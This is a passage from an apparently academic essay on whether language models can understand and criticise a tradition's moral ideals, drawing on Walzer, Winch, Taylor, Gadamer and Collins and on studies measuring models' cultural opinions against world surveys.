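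For cloaks and lenders this reply may be enough. It does less for equality, because an expert cannot inspect equality the way one can inspect an elm. One can still say that "equality" in a model's output is the community's own word, with the same history behind it, and not a lookalike. This matters because a critic who used a lookalike would be talking about something else. But Putnam's example works because a person can refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them. A speaker could likewise use the community's word "equality" without knowing how to apply it to a dispute about wages. Reference through a community makes part 4 possible but does not guarantee part 2 or part 3.

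A model may have internal knowledge, or its output may merely happen to fit. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies ties tacit knowledge to the internal causes of behavior, whereas Collins ties it to socialisation. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge, because programmers store its rules as statements that the system looks up. At the other extreme, a system may only conform to a rule. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its results might fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears as well as they fit a rule about the shape of pupils, and the results alone don't show which rule, if either, describes what happens inside.

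Tacit knowledge lies between these two. The system contains a structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the relevant behavior, but it doesn't store the rule in readable form. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding thinks the design of current language models lets them meet these conditions. She cites experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located a model's representation of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed the location to Berlin. The model then gave other answers consistent with the change, such as that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Changing a phrase learned by rote would not have affected those other answers. Budding calls the evidence convincing but preliminary, and she acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether such states count as knowledge, since a system might have them without possessing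 the concepts involved.

It matters whether a model knows an ideal or only conforms to it. If a model condemns the lender who keeps the cloak, its answer fits the principle that nobody may profit from a poor man's need, but it fits equally well a habit of condemning whatever people condemn in biblical language. Meng's method suggests a way to test which explains the answer. Researchers would look for a structure that contributes to the model's verdicts on the cloak, the false measures and a modern payday loan, then alter it and see whether all three verdicts changed together. The Eiffel Tower is an easier subject because its location has one right answer. If the experiment worked for equality, it would show that the model consistently applies some reading of the ideal, but the people whose ideal it is could still reject that reading.

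## The view that understanding requires taking part

Some philosophers hold that nobody can understand a tradition's ideals without taking part in the way of life that gives those ideals their use. They could accept that a model consistently applies some reading of equality and still deny that it understands what equality means to the people who live by it. They think people learn an ideal by acting on it among others who correct them, and that someone who only reads the resulting texts misses what those people learned through practice. If they are right, a model's difficulties begin with part 2 of interpretive access, applying norms to new cases, and continue into parts 3 and 4.

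### Knowing how to go on

Peter Winch set out the argument in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), building on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. He imagines one person writing 1, 3, 5, 7 on a blackboard and asking another to continue the series. The second person gives the obvious answer, 9, 11, 13, 15, but the first rejects it and writes 1, 3, 5, 7 again before going on to larger numbers. The first person keeps rejecting the second's attempts, until the second can fairly say that the first isn't following a rule at all. Any finite row of numbers fits many rules, so the row alone doesn't determine what counts as going on in the same way. Winch thinks a shared practice determines this. People who have learned the practice go on alike, and they can recognize and correct one another's mistakes. If nobody could ever catch a person in a mistake, it would make no sense to say that the person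 was following a rule.

Moral rules raise the same problem. If a man pledges the car he sleeps in for a loan, most readers would extend the Exodus law to it. The law is about a garment, but its stated reason is that the poor man has nothing else to sleep in. If he pledges the phone he uses to find day work, the phone may be more like a millstone than a cloak. Another biblical law forbids lenders to take a millstone as security, because people live by it (Deuteronomy 24:6). Neither text settles how similar the new case must be for the law to apply. Winch would say that members of the tradition can judge because other members have corrected their judgments in earlier cases.

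Winch also criticized the sociologist Max Weber for wanting to check interpretations of people's conduct against statistics. He argued that someone could know how probable each Chinese word was without understanding Chinese, or even realizing that it was a language. This is a weaker objection to language models than it sounds, because their probabilities reflect much more than how often each word occurs.

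Winch's point about correction is harder to answer. Pretraining corrects a model only toward the words that writers wrote, even where a commentator took the worse view of the pledge. Post-training comes closer to what Winch had in mind, but the correction comes from within the practice only if the person scoring the answers takes part in it.

Winch says a historian of religion needs some religious feeling to make sense of a religious movement, which is a weaker requirement than joining it. He mentions the parable in Luke 18 in which a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men and a tax collector begs for mercy. Whether the two men are doing the same kind of thing depends on what prayer is, and Winch calls that a religious question. A reader might answer it from experience of a different religion. Winch's view therefore allows historians like Darnton to understand practices they never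 joined, since they could draw on their own experience of work and laughter. The weaker requirement doesn't obviously help a model, which has taken part in no practice by the end of pretraining.

### Meanings that make a practice possible

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a related argument in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), which he aimed at political scientists who studied cultures by surveying people's opinions. His example is negotiation. In societies like Taylor's, two separate parties with different aims can enter negotiations, bargain in good or bad faith, and break off. People may think negotiation is noble or tedious, and a survey can record that. But nobody could negotiate without distinctions like the one between entering and breaking off, so these distinctions aren't opinions about negotiation. Taylor contrasts this with the traditional Japanese village,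 whose social life rested on consensus. The villagers had ways of deciding things together that didn't involve bargaining. If two opposed parties had formed and each had tried to push the other into a settlement, the villagers would have felt that the consensus had been destroyed.

Taylor holds that such meanings constitute the practice. Even opponents share them: an employer and a striker both know what it means to walk out of talks. People seldom write these meanings down because they seldom imagine an alternative. A critic who lacks them can misunderstand a practice before he even considers the ideals behind it. For example, if he condemns the village because the minority had no vote, he wrongly treats its way of deciding as a flawed version of his own.

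This is a serious difficulty for anyone who works from texts, but Taylor's own example weakens it. He took the village from a book by the historian Thomas C. Smith, and his readers learn about it from an article. People can therefore put constitutive meanings into words, usually after a comparison with another society has made them visible. A model trained on records of both villages and factories has the materials for such a comparison. The argument gives good reason to think that insiders leave a great deal out, but it doesn't show that writing can't convey it.

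Taylor has a second argument, which doesn't depend on what people write down. He says that to explain shame we have to describe shameful situations, and to explain what makes them shameful we have to mention responses such as hiding oneself, which make sense only as responses to shame. The explanation is circular, and people come to understand it by having felt shame. Taylor says that the right answer to someone who cannot see the point of an interpretation may be "change yourself". A model can learn how all these terms are connected without ever having felt shame. Piantadosi and Hill would reply that the connections are most of the meaning. That reply seems better for negotiation, which consists largely of public acts that anyone can describe, than for shame. Honor, which critics often appeal to, is partly like negotiation and partly like shame.

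### Reading from a horizon

In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued that every reader starts from a horizon, meaning what they can see from their place in history. A horizon includes presuppositions that the reader absorbed from a tradition before examining them. Gadamer thought that these make understanding possible, because a reader without expectations would have no questions to ask of a text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics* describes the process as circular, since readers reach a new understanding by revisiting the presuppositions behind their current one. It adds that Gadamer linked interpretation to formation, the broadening of a person through education and varied experience. For example, someone who reads Thucydides may conclude that prudent argument isn't always enough to prevent a war, and then think differently about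 politics in their own country.

Gadamer also held that understanding a text includes applying it to one's own situation. His examples were the judge and the preacher. A judge understands a statute partly by working out what it requires in the case before the court. Amos likewise understood the story of Egypt partly by seeing what it meant for the grain market.

Pinell, in "Does Artificial Intelligence Speak Our Language?" (2024), uses Gadamer to argue that generative language models lack world, understanding, community and tradition. Gadamer sees these as connected. Speakers share a world that their language opens to them, come to understand it by reaching agreement with one another, and carry on a tradition that shaped them before they could judge it.

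The argument that a model cannot take part is weakest when applied to tradition. A model absorbs presuppositions from a body of writing without choosing them, before anyone asks it a question. Gadamer thinks people acquire theirs in a fairly similar way. A clearer difference is that a surprising text can permanently change a reader, whereas a conversation ordinarily leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

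A model may not have a steady horizon either. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann, in *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, asked four models to interpret religious, philosophical, poetic and conversational texts, and found that the readings varied considerably and could not be reproduced. A person usually interprets a psalm in much the same way from one day to the next. But developers build some randomness into how models choose words, so part of this variation is weak evidence about a model's standpoint. A text can also have several good readings, as Kommers, Ahnert and Antoniak (2026) insist in *Computational hermeneutics*, where they propose ways to evaluate models.

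Gadamer's account requires that a text be applied to a situation, but the situation need not be the interpreter's own. A judge, for example, applies a statute to other people's disputes. Application looks like a harder requirement for a language model because it has no situation of its own, but a user can supply one by describing it. The model's reading will then be only as good as the description, and a user may leave out something important because he doesn't know it matters.

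### What surrounds a word

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt uses "co-text" for the text around a word, which is what models get instead of a situation. Context includes co-text but also the speakers, their behavior, and the world they live in. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the surrounding sentences. Firth said that we know a word by its company, and linguists later measured that company by counting co-text.

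Durt responds to an argument by the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Manning says that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai still learns something of the word's meaning when told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. He concludes that meaning consists in a network of connections between words, and that models learn such networks. Durt answers that the definition helps this person because she already knows what instruments are and what it is to play one. Someone who knew only how Chinese characters relate to one another would learn very little from a book in Chinese. Babies also understand a good deal about the people around them before they know any words. Manning's example, like Madeleine's case, therefore shows what language can add to a life but not what it can do on its own.

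Durt thinks a model can get far without taking part in a culture's life, because co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well. People wrote the texts in real situations and left traces of those situations in their choice of words. He and Manning still disagree about the word "understanding", but they need not disagree much about what a model can do. The remaining question is where co-text fails to make up for missing context.

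### Upbringing and correction

Collins has looked for such failures. His imitation games supplied some of the best evidence that talk can replace practice, but he doesn't think that training gives a model the right kind of exposure to talk. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins 2024) divides human socialisation into three stages. In primary socialisation, infants and toddlers learn their native language in the family, along with a basic moral understanding that includes the difference between truth and lies. Secondary socialisation happens largely at school, where children learn to write, and tertiary socialisation happens in universities and specialised occupations. Models skip the first stage. Their makers train them on the internet and then try to bring them into line with accepted ethics, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. This reverses the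 order in children, who have some moral sense before they learn anything specialised.

When Collins asked an early version of ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One had an error in its title and a wrong date, one apparently did not exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. Collins says the system does not "know" the difference between true and false. The example shows that the system was unreliable, but it can't show that the lack of a childhood was the cause. The training objective has no term for truth, which would explain the invented books just as well.

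The idea of retrospective socialisation is more useful for judging a would-be critic, because it draws attention to who does the correcting. Collins says the public must watch who is socialising the models and make sure the models don't socialise people. He allows that models might acquire something equivalent to primary socialisation if they learn to understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

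Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, move from morals to science, though they believe the argument holds for every kind of knowledge. They revisit a survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor that attacked the standard detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum. One physicist called the paper professionally done and its figures clear, but all of them recognized it as fringe work and chose not to study it.

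Collins compiled eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. Their training had already directed their attention elsewhere, and they had never come across the journal, the author, or any similar article. They also noticed that the author had accomplished little and that he and the journal belonged to a closed circle of citations. The last two reasons were unspoken aspects of style and a general weariness with cranky attacks on relativity.

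Collins and Thorne say physicists acquire nearly all of this judgment by talking in small, closed groups that no model can join. Yet a program with good citation records could check several of the eight reasons, such as the obscure journal and the closed circle. They admit that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone, but argue that a purely statistical filter would also reject every radical innovation, since new ideas are always rare at first. Physicists know about this risk, and one volunteered that he might be missing an unknown Einstein.

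This part of their argument matters most for social criticism. A critic's new reading of a tradition is at first as rare in the written record as a crank's. Members tell the two apart partly by knowing who is speaking and what other members think of him. A model that relies on frequency would be worst at recognizing new readings, the kind Walzer prizes most. But members misjudge new readings too, and a rare reading can be well argued from common sources, as Amos's was. A reader can judge the quality of such an argument from the text without knowing the speaker's reputation.

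Some knowledge also starts out unwritten and gets written down later. Scientists who built an early type of gas laser from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode, and had a chance of success. This mounting kept an electrical lead short. Builders could get it right without knowing why that mattered, which scientists later explained in writing. Collins and Thorne argue that by the time such knowledge is written down, the frontier has moved, and people there are again relying on things nobody has written down. If traditions work the same way, a model will do better with their settled ideals than with what members have only begun to argue about.

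### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also ran a test based on the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching is better, because the first choice has only a one-in-three chance of being the car. In 2023 Colin Fraser, a blogger, told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had inserted a fix, not because the model's reasoning had improved.

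To test this, Collins and Thorne wanted a variation that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025 they told 20 models that the survivors of an apocalypse had agreed to play the game. The contestant had chosen box A, and the host had opened box C to show a goat. They asked whether the contestant should switch, and all 20 models advised switching to B. Several mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered which prize a survivor would want. Collins and Thorne put the same question to people, after explaining the original puzzle and its solution. Ten people gave usable answers, and all ten raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car, for milk or meat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which hides one with a probability of two-thirds. Some of the ten got the odds wrong but still saw that the goat might be the better prize.

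The contrast is striking, but the comparison was uneven. The people had just heard the standard solution, so they had reason to wonder why the question mentioned the apocalypse, while the models received only the prompt. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. Half of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT or Gemini, so their results were not independent. Developers have released much stronger models since.

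The explanation is also difficult to refute. Collins and Thorne predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, because people will have written about it. If models do, the result will fit their theory and the theory that models have become better at reasoning equally well. Only a supply of new puzzles could distinguish the two. They also report a case that is awkward for their theory. In this version nobody could see through the doors, but each goat had left droppings as it went in. ChatGPT made no mistake, and Collins and Thorne admit that they find its success puzzling.

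The test also does not clearly favor participants over readers. None of the ten people had lived through an apocalypse. They imagined one, using what they knew about hunger and perhaps what they had read or seen in films. Unlike the models, they noticed without prompting that an unusual detail changed what was worth having. A social critic constantly needs that ability. For example, the law of the pledge makes sense only to someone who sees that a cloak is worth more to its owner at night.

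A model can also fail because a standard answer is too well established. Collins and Thorne, following work in machine learning, call this overshadowing. Nikhil Anand, another blogger, told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%, as though this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. A model could make the same mistake when interpreting a case that resembles a famous one. Suppose a lender returns the cloak every evening but charges for returning it. A model trained on centuries of commentary about lenders who keep cloaks might give the usual verdict, that he has obeyed the law, and overlook the fee.

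People raised in a tradition can also let its best-known stories overshadow the details of a question, so taking part doesn't guarantee against this error. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson found in 1981 that many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.

### Whether models already take part

One reply to Collins and Thorne is that corpora contain plenty of talk, including court testimony, parliamentary debates, oral histories and arguments on internet forums. These records help more with traditions whose members argue in public than with those whose important conversations happen at home or in closed committees. People who know they are being recorded may also speak differently.

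Developers can also train models on speech and images. Durt says that models have direct access only to written text, even when it represents sound or video. That is true only if "text" covers any sequence of tokens, because developers can convert a recording into tokens without first putting it into words. A recording keeps the tone of voice that would show whether "a very insightful paper" was sarcastic. Durt could still say that the model relates tokens only to other tokens, but the tokens now carry some of the context he thought was missing.

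Collins and Thorne concede more than Durt does. They can imagine a model placed among gravitational-wave physicists and learning from their conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. The model would lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but so did Collins. Collins and Thorne worry about how anyone would control what it absorbed, since scientists decide carefully who may join their conversations. These objections concern the order, selection and control of what a model hears, and they don't rule out a machine learning a group's understanding. On this version of the view, the question is what kind of exposure a model needs.

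Others argue that models already take part in language because people talk to them. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives the example of a model telling a user that the capital of France is Paris. Users rely on the answer, draw conclusions from it, and challenge it, and the model adjusts in response. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, denies that such an answer has any content. Another common objection is that speakers must intend their hearers to recognize what they are trying to do. Leighton replies that this requirement would exclude a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. He concludes that models are norm-sensitive participants in linguistic practice because they respond to the standards people use to judge what others say. He does not consider them norm-responsible agents, who treat their claims as commitments and can be held to account for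 them.

Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of a world. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi had argued that a language model builds a coherent world of its own, without reference to ours and without a culture behind it. Denson, following Donald Davidson, objects that it makes little sense to speak of a separate world here, and holds that models intervene in the one world people share. This bears on Pinell's charge that models lack a world. If Denson is right, what a model writes about debt is about the debts people owe and can affect how they treat one another, though having such effects is much less than having a practical understanding of the shared world.

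Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that language models are not communicative agents. He relies on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a person who speaks to reach an understanding makes three claims at once: that what he says is true, that it is right by norms he shares with his hearers, and that he is sincere. These claims depend, in order, on the speaker's relations to the natural world, to other people, and to his own inner life. Monti argues that a model has none of these relations. In his view, it gives a communicative performance but has communicative competence only in a derivative sense, which depends on the claims people made in the texts it learned from.

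Monti and Leighton agree about most of the facts. Both think that models produce appropriate language without beliefs or commitments behind it. They differ over how much a speaker needs such beliefs and commitments, and the answer depends on why one asks. For Winch's purposes, the test is whether others can correct the speaker and whether the speaker then goes on correctly. A user can correct a model about the pledge, and it may apply the correction properly for the rest of the conversation, but the correction ordinarily doesn't carry over to the next user. Members of a community keep the practice alive by remembering corrections and correcting others, and models have at most a small part in that.

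### Understanding and having a stake

Habermas's second claim requires a speaker both to understand a norm and to stand in a relation to the people it binds. People discussing language models often treat these as one requirement and conclude that a model cannot understand because it has nothing to lose. But a person can meet either requirement without the other. Collins understood the physicists' dispute about noise, though by his own account nothing depended on what he thought. A small child whose parents have pledged the family's blankets has a lot at stake but understands nothing about loans. Part 5 of interpretive access concerns having a stake, and it isn't obvious whether lacking one makes a reading worse or only affects who has the right to voice it.

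In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), the American philosopher John Haugeland argued that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. People make sense of what they read partly by caring about the sort of thing it describes, which is a reason to think that a reader who doesn't care will read worse. Someone who has been cold at night sees at once why the law of the pledge has a deadline. The apocalypse puzzle offers some support, because the ten people took food into account and the models did not. But this kind of caring comes from having a body and a life, and a foreigner has it as much as an Israelite does, so the argument gives no reason to think that a reader needs a stake in Israelite society.

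A stake in the society can improve a reading by giving people a reason to look closely at what is going on, but it can also give them a reason to ignore it. The lenders at Beth-El had a stake, and so did Amaziah, whose position depended on the shrine. Most people who read the tradition apologetically were members with something to lose. Because of this risk, courts disqualify a judge who has a personal interest in a case, though they let interested parties argue.

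The quality of a reading is separate from the right to voice it. Suppose a merchant from Damascus had used Amos's exact words to accuse the lenders of lying down on pledged garments. The accusation would have been just as accurate, and the crowd could have checked it against a law they knew, but they might well have told him to mind his own business. Amaziah says something like this to Amos, who came from the southern kingdom, when he tells him to go back to Judah and prophesy there (7:12). He challenges Amos's right to speak at Beth-El but doesn't dispute his reading of the law.

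Law also distinguishes how well someone reads a text from whether their reading is binding. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers, where some scholars and judges want them to help decide what contracts and statutes mean. A law student may read a contract better than the judge, but the judge's reading still binds the parties. Similarly, a better model might correct a bad reading of a contract, but no improvement in reading would give it a judge's authority.

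The separation is less clear when a critic proposes a new ranking. When Amos puts justice above festivals, burnt offerings and songs (5:21–24), he is partly reporting what the tradition implies and partly proposing how its members should live. A member who makes such a proposal will have to live by it too, and his hearers can reasonably take his willingness to do so as evidence that he is sincere and has thought about what it would involve. A model's proposal lacks that evidence, so members have to examine its arguments more carefully, and they will be the ones who bear the burdens if they adopt it. Having a stake also affects whether anyone makes the proposal at all. Someone who is harmed by a practice, or who shares a life with people it harms, has a reason to keep returning to it, whereas a model usually considers it only when asked.

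## The view that a model trained on everything is a detached critic

A model could understand every tradition in its corpus and still argue from outside all of them. Someone can accept that texts convey a tradition's ideals and still object that a model trained on the writings of Jordan, Finland and everywhere else has no more reason to argue from Jordanian ideals than from Finnish ones. On this view, the model can criticize Jordan only by relying on what all traditions share or by applying standards from somewhere else. Walzer gave his lectures long before anyone built such a model, but the imaginary figures he used to describe detached critics make the objection easier to state.

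### Travelers, a hotel and a judge

Walzer imagines travelers from different countries who meet in a neutral place, such as outer space, and have to cooperate for a while. To stop them from insisting on their own values, we take away their knowledge of those values. Language carries much of that knowledge, so we also make them forget their own languages and speak a pidgin that draws equally on all of them. They may well agree on principles for living together there, but Walzer sees no reason why they should take those principles home. He compares them to people who have forgotten their homes and must design rooms that any of them could live in. They would come up with something like a Hilton, with identical rooms. They might be glad of the shelter, but they would have no duty to go on living there.

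Walzer meant the story of the travelers as a caricature of John Rawls's followers. It resembles pretraining in that one set of parameters has to serve every language in the corpus. But the travelers agree because they have forgotten their values, whereas a model retains a great deal about everybody's. Thomas Nagel described the difficulty this creates. When we take up the objective standpoint, he wrote, there seem to be "too many of them" rather than none, and they drown out the values that arise from our own lives. Walzer grants that a detached person could still pick out the values that now seem best to him, but doubts that he would defend them with much passion in any particular place. He also warns that someone whose own values have been drowned out may prefer to replace his society altogether.

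The imperial judge has the opposite problem, because his principles come from a particular society, but not the one he judges. He sits in a colony and rigorously applies the "advanced" principles of the capital. Walzer allows that he means well. He may even be a native of the colony who studied in Paris or Oxford, would have liked to stay there, and came back out of duty.

Walzer's last figure comes from Montesquieu's *Persian Letters* (1721), in which an imaginary Persian named Usbek visits France and describes its customs as a puzzled stranger would. Montesquieu, a well-connected Frenchman, is the real critic, and Walzer calls the Persian's naivety a mask for French sophistication. The charge against language models reverses this. If a model criticizes Jordanian family law in fluent Arabic, with apt verses from the Quran, the language and the verses could mask an outsider.

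A foreign origin doesn't prove the charge, since Walzer's connected critic may also bring ideas home from abroad and look for local grounds for them. If the verses support the argument, a Jordanian reader can check that they do. The mask is a problem when the model would have reached the same conclusion whatever the verses said. One test would be to ask a model the same question about two traditions whose texts support different answers. If it is interpreting the texts, its conclusions should sometimes differ between the traditions, whereas an imperial judge should reach the same conclusion about both.

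### Nowhere, the center or the developer

The three versions of this charge give different causes for a model's detachment. In the nowhere version, training on everything cancels out what is distinctive in each tradition and leaves the thin principles the travelers would agree on. In the center version, a few rich and heavily documented societies dominate the corpus, and the model applies their standards to everyone. In the developer version, the model's values come from post-training, in which a company writes principles and chooses the people who rate the answers. The model may then argue from an outlook that no society has ever lived by, and the company would resemble the legislators on Walzer's path of invention.

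If the nowhere version is right, a model's answers to moral questions should fall near the middle of the world's societies, and naming a country in the prompt should barely change them. The center version predicts that pretraining alone will make the answers resemble those of one group of countries. If the developer version is right, post-training should change the answers, and companies with different aims should produce models with different values. More than one version can be partly true, since the corpus could give a model initial values that post-training then changes.

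### Why a model of everyone might still argue locally

All three versions face the same reply, which is that a model's predictions depend on the text it has been given. Suppose we could sort everyone who has ever written into cultures, and call a culture c. The probability of a piece of text after a given prompt would then be

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}, c)$$

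The first factor is the probability, given the prompt, that the writer belongs to culture c. The second is the probability that a writer from that culture would continue the prompt this way. The formula multiplies the two for each culture and adds the results.

Suppose two societies have written about whether grown children need their parents' permission to marry. Society A produced 80% of the writing, and 20% of its writers say yes. Society B produced the other 20%, and 70% of its writers say yes. If the prompt gives no hint of which society the writer is from, a model that has learned these proportions outputs yes with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, which matches neither society. If the wording makes it 95% likely that the writer is from B, the probability becomes 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.675, close to B's 70%.

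A model of the whole could therefore answer almost exactly as one society would, as long as the prompt identifies that society. Even without a hint, it wouldn't produce a pidgin, because a mixture of this kind keeps all the languages, whereas the travelers lost theirs. Each answer would read as if someone from A or someone from B had written it, and the 30% figure would appear only in a count of many answers.

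This formula is an idealization. Once someone has sorted the writers by culture, it holds for them by the rules of probability, but a model's parameters may not come close to it, particularly for a society that wrote little. The sorting is also artificial, because people belong to several cultures at once and a model has no list of cultures inside it. A prompt that mentions Jordan may lead the model to draw on what foreigners have written about Jordanians as well as what Jordanians have written.

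Post-training takes a model further from the formula, because it rewards answers that score well, whether or not people would have written them. If raters prefer one outlook whatever the question, training will favor that outlook, and the place named in the prompt will matter less. Rewards can also exaggerate a majority. If 70% of a society would say yes to a question, a model may learn to answer yes for that society every time, and a critic who relied on it would miss the people who already disagree. But a developer could instead reward answers that fit the place in the prompt, so only tests can settle whether post-training weakens the reply.

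### Whether a model is a critic at all

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject an assumption behind the whole dispute, that large models are intelligent agents. They class models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. They compare a model's summary of human writing to a price, which, as the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out, sums up what countless producers and buyers know, although none of them understands the whole. The model's summary is similarly useful and "lossy", meaning that it is incomplete and selective, and the original can't be recovered from it. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a job application, she is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The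 Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) restates the view and calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

If this is right, the model is no more a critic than a library is, and the critic is the person who uses it. A Jordanian who uses a model to find passages against a practice in her own country may be as connected to her society as Amos was to his. This clarifies who the critic is but doesn't answer the charge of detachment, because a model's summary can be biased, and she may carry that bias into her own criticism. Farrell and colleagues say that models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, which could make cultures more alike. As a remedy, they suggest having several models that encode different perspectives debate one another.

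The comparison to a library catalog fits a pretrained predictor of text better than an assistant. A catalog doesn't recommend one reading of equality over another, but a user who asks an assistant what is wrong with her country's inheritance law will usually get a judgment along with the references. It still makes sense to ask whose standards that judgment reflects, even if the assistant isn't someone who can hold standards.

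### Giving models the world's surveys

Researchers have mostly approached that question by giving models surveys that people in many countries have already answered. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled 2,556 multiple-choice questions into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Most came from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and the rest from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and work. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, recorded the probability that one of the company's models gave to each possible answer. They measured how closely those probabilities matched the shares of people in each country who chose each answer.

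The model's answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked how someone from a named country would respond, the answers became most similar to that country's. Translating the questions didn't have this effect. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

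A question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable shows how much an overall similarity score can hide. About 31% of Americans and about 31% of Russians call it unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default, and 73.9% when the researchers asked how a Russian would answer. Any weighted average of American and Russian opinion would be about 31%, so neither figure is a faithful blend of the two. In terms of the formula, the second prompt clearly identified the culture, but the model was wrong about what Russians think. It gave only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", the answer that 42.1% of Russians choose.

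The default answer is a problem for the center version because it was also far from American opinion. The model mostly chose "depends on the situation" and added that an AI system has no personal beliefs about such things. American survey respondents don't talk like that, and the manner almost certainly came from post-training. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. But Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human ratings and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries' opinions the model's answers resembled. The ratings came mainly from North Americans, and most of the pretraining text was in English, so both stages may have moved the answers toward the opinions of the same countries.

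Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of the world's values developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map condenses answers to ten survey questions into two dimensions. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers asked each model to answer the questions as an average human being and measured its distance on the map from 107 countries and territories. They then tried cultural prompting, in which they told each model to answer as someone born and living in a particular society.

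| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance with cultural prompting | Countries and territories where prompting helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was very close to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned toward self-expression values. The survey data show that an average person would not be so close to Finland, so this counts against the claim that the model has no particular cultural standpoint. The models differed much more on the dimension from traditional to secular values, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional.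 These models came from one company and presumably learned from similar text, which suggests that post-training caused the differences. Tao and colleagues suspect the same, but say they can only speculate because OpenAI has published little about how it trained the later models.

Cultural prompting partly supports the reply from conditioning. For Jordan it reduced GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model had learned something about Jordanian opinion that its default answers didn't show. But for Finland it increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, and results also got worse for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Taiwan. Perhaps naming a country elicits whatever writers think sets its people apart, which would exaggerate those traits. The model's default answers were close to Finland's, but it could not give Finnish answers when asked for them. Its position near Finland on the map was therefore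 a coincidence, not a sign that its answers drew on a Finnish tradition.

### How much the surveys can show

Survey results of this kind are sensitive to how the questions are presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the typical difference between countries.

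In another, less direct test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models' ratings showed which applicants they preferred. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the applicants greatly changed some preferences, including that between long-term and short-term outlooks, but hardly affected others, such as attitudes to hierarchy.

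The researchers then used prompts to steer the models toward each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. When a program tuned the prompt on half the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from different countries are better stand-ins for one another than the models are for any of them.

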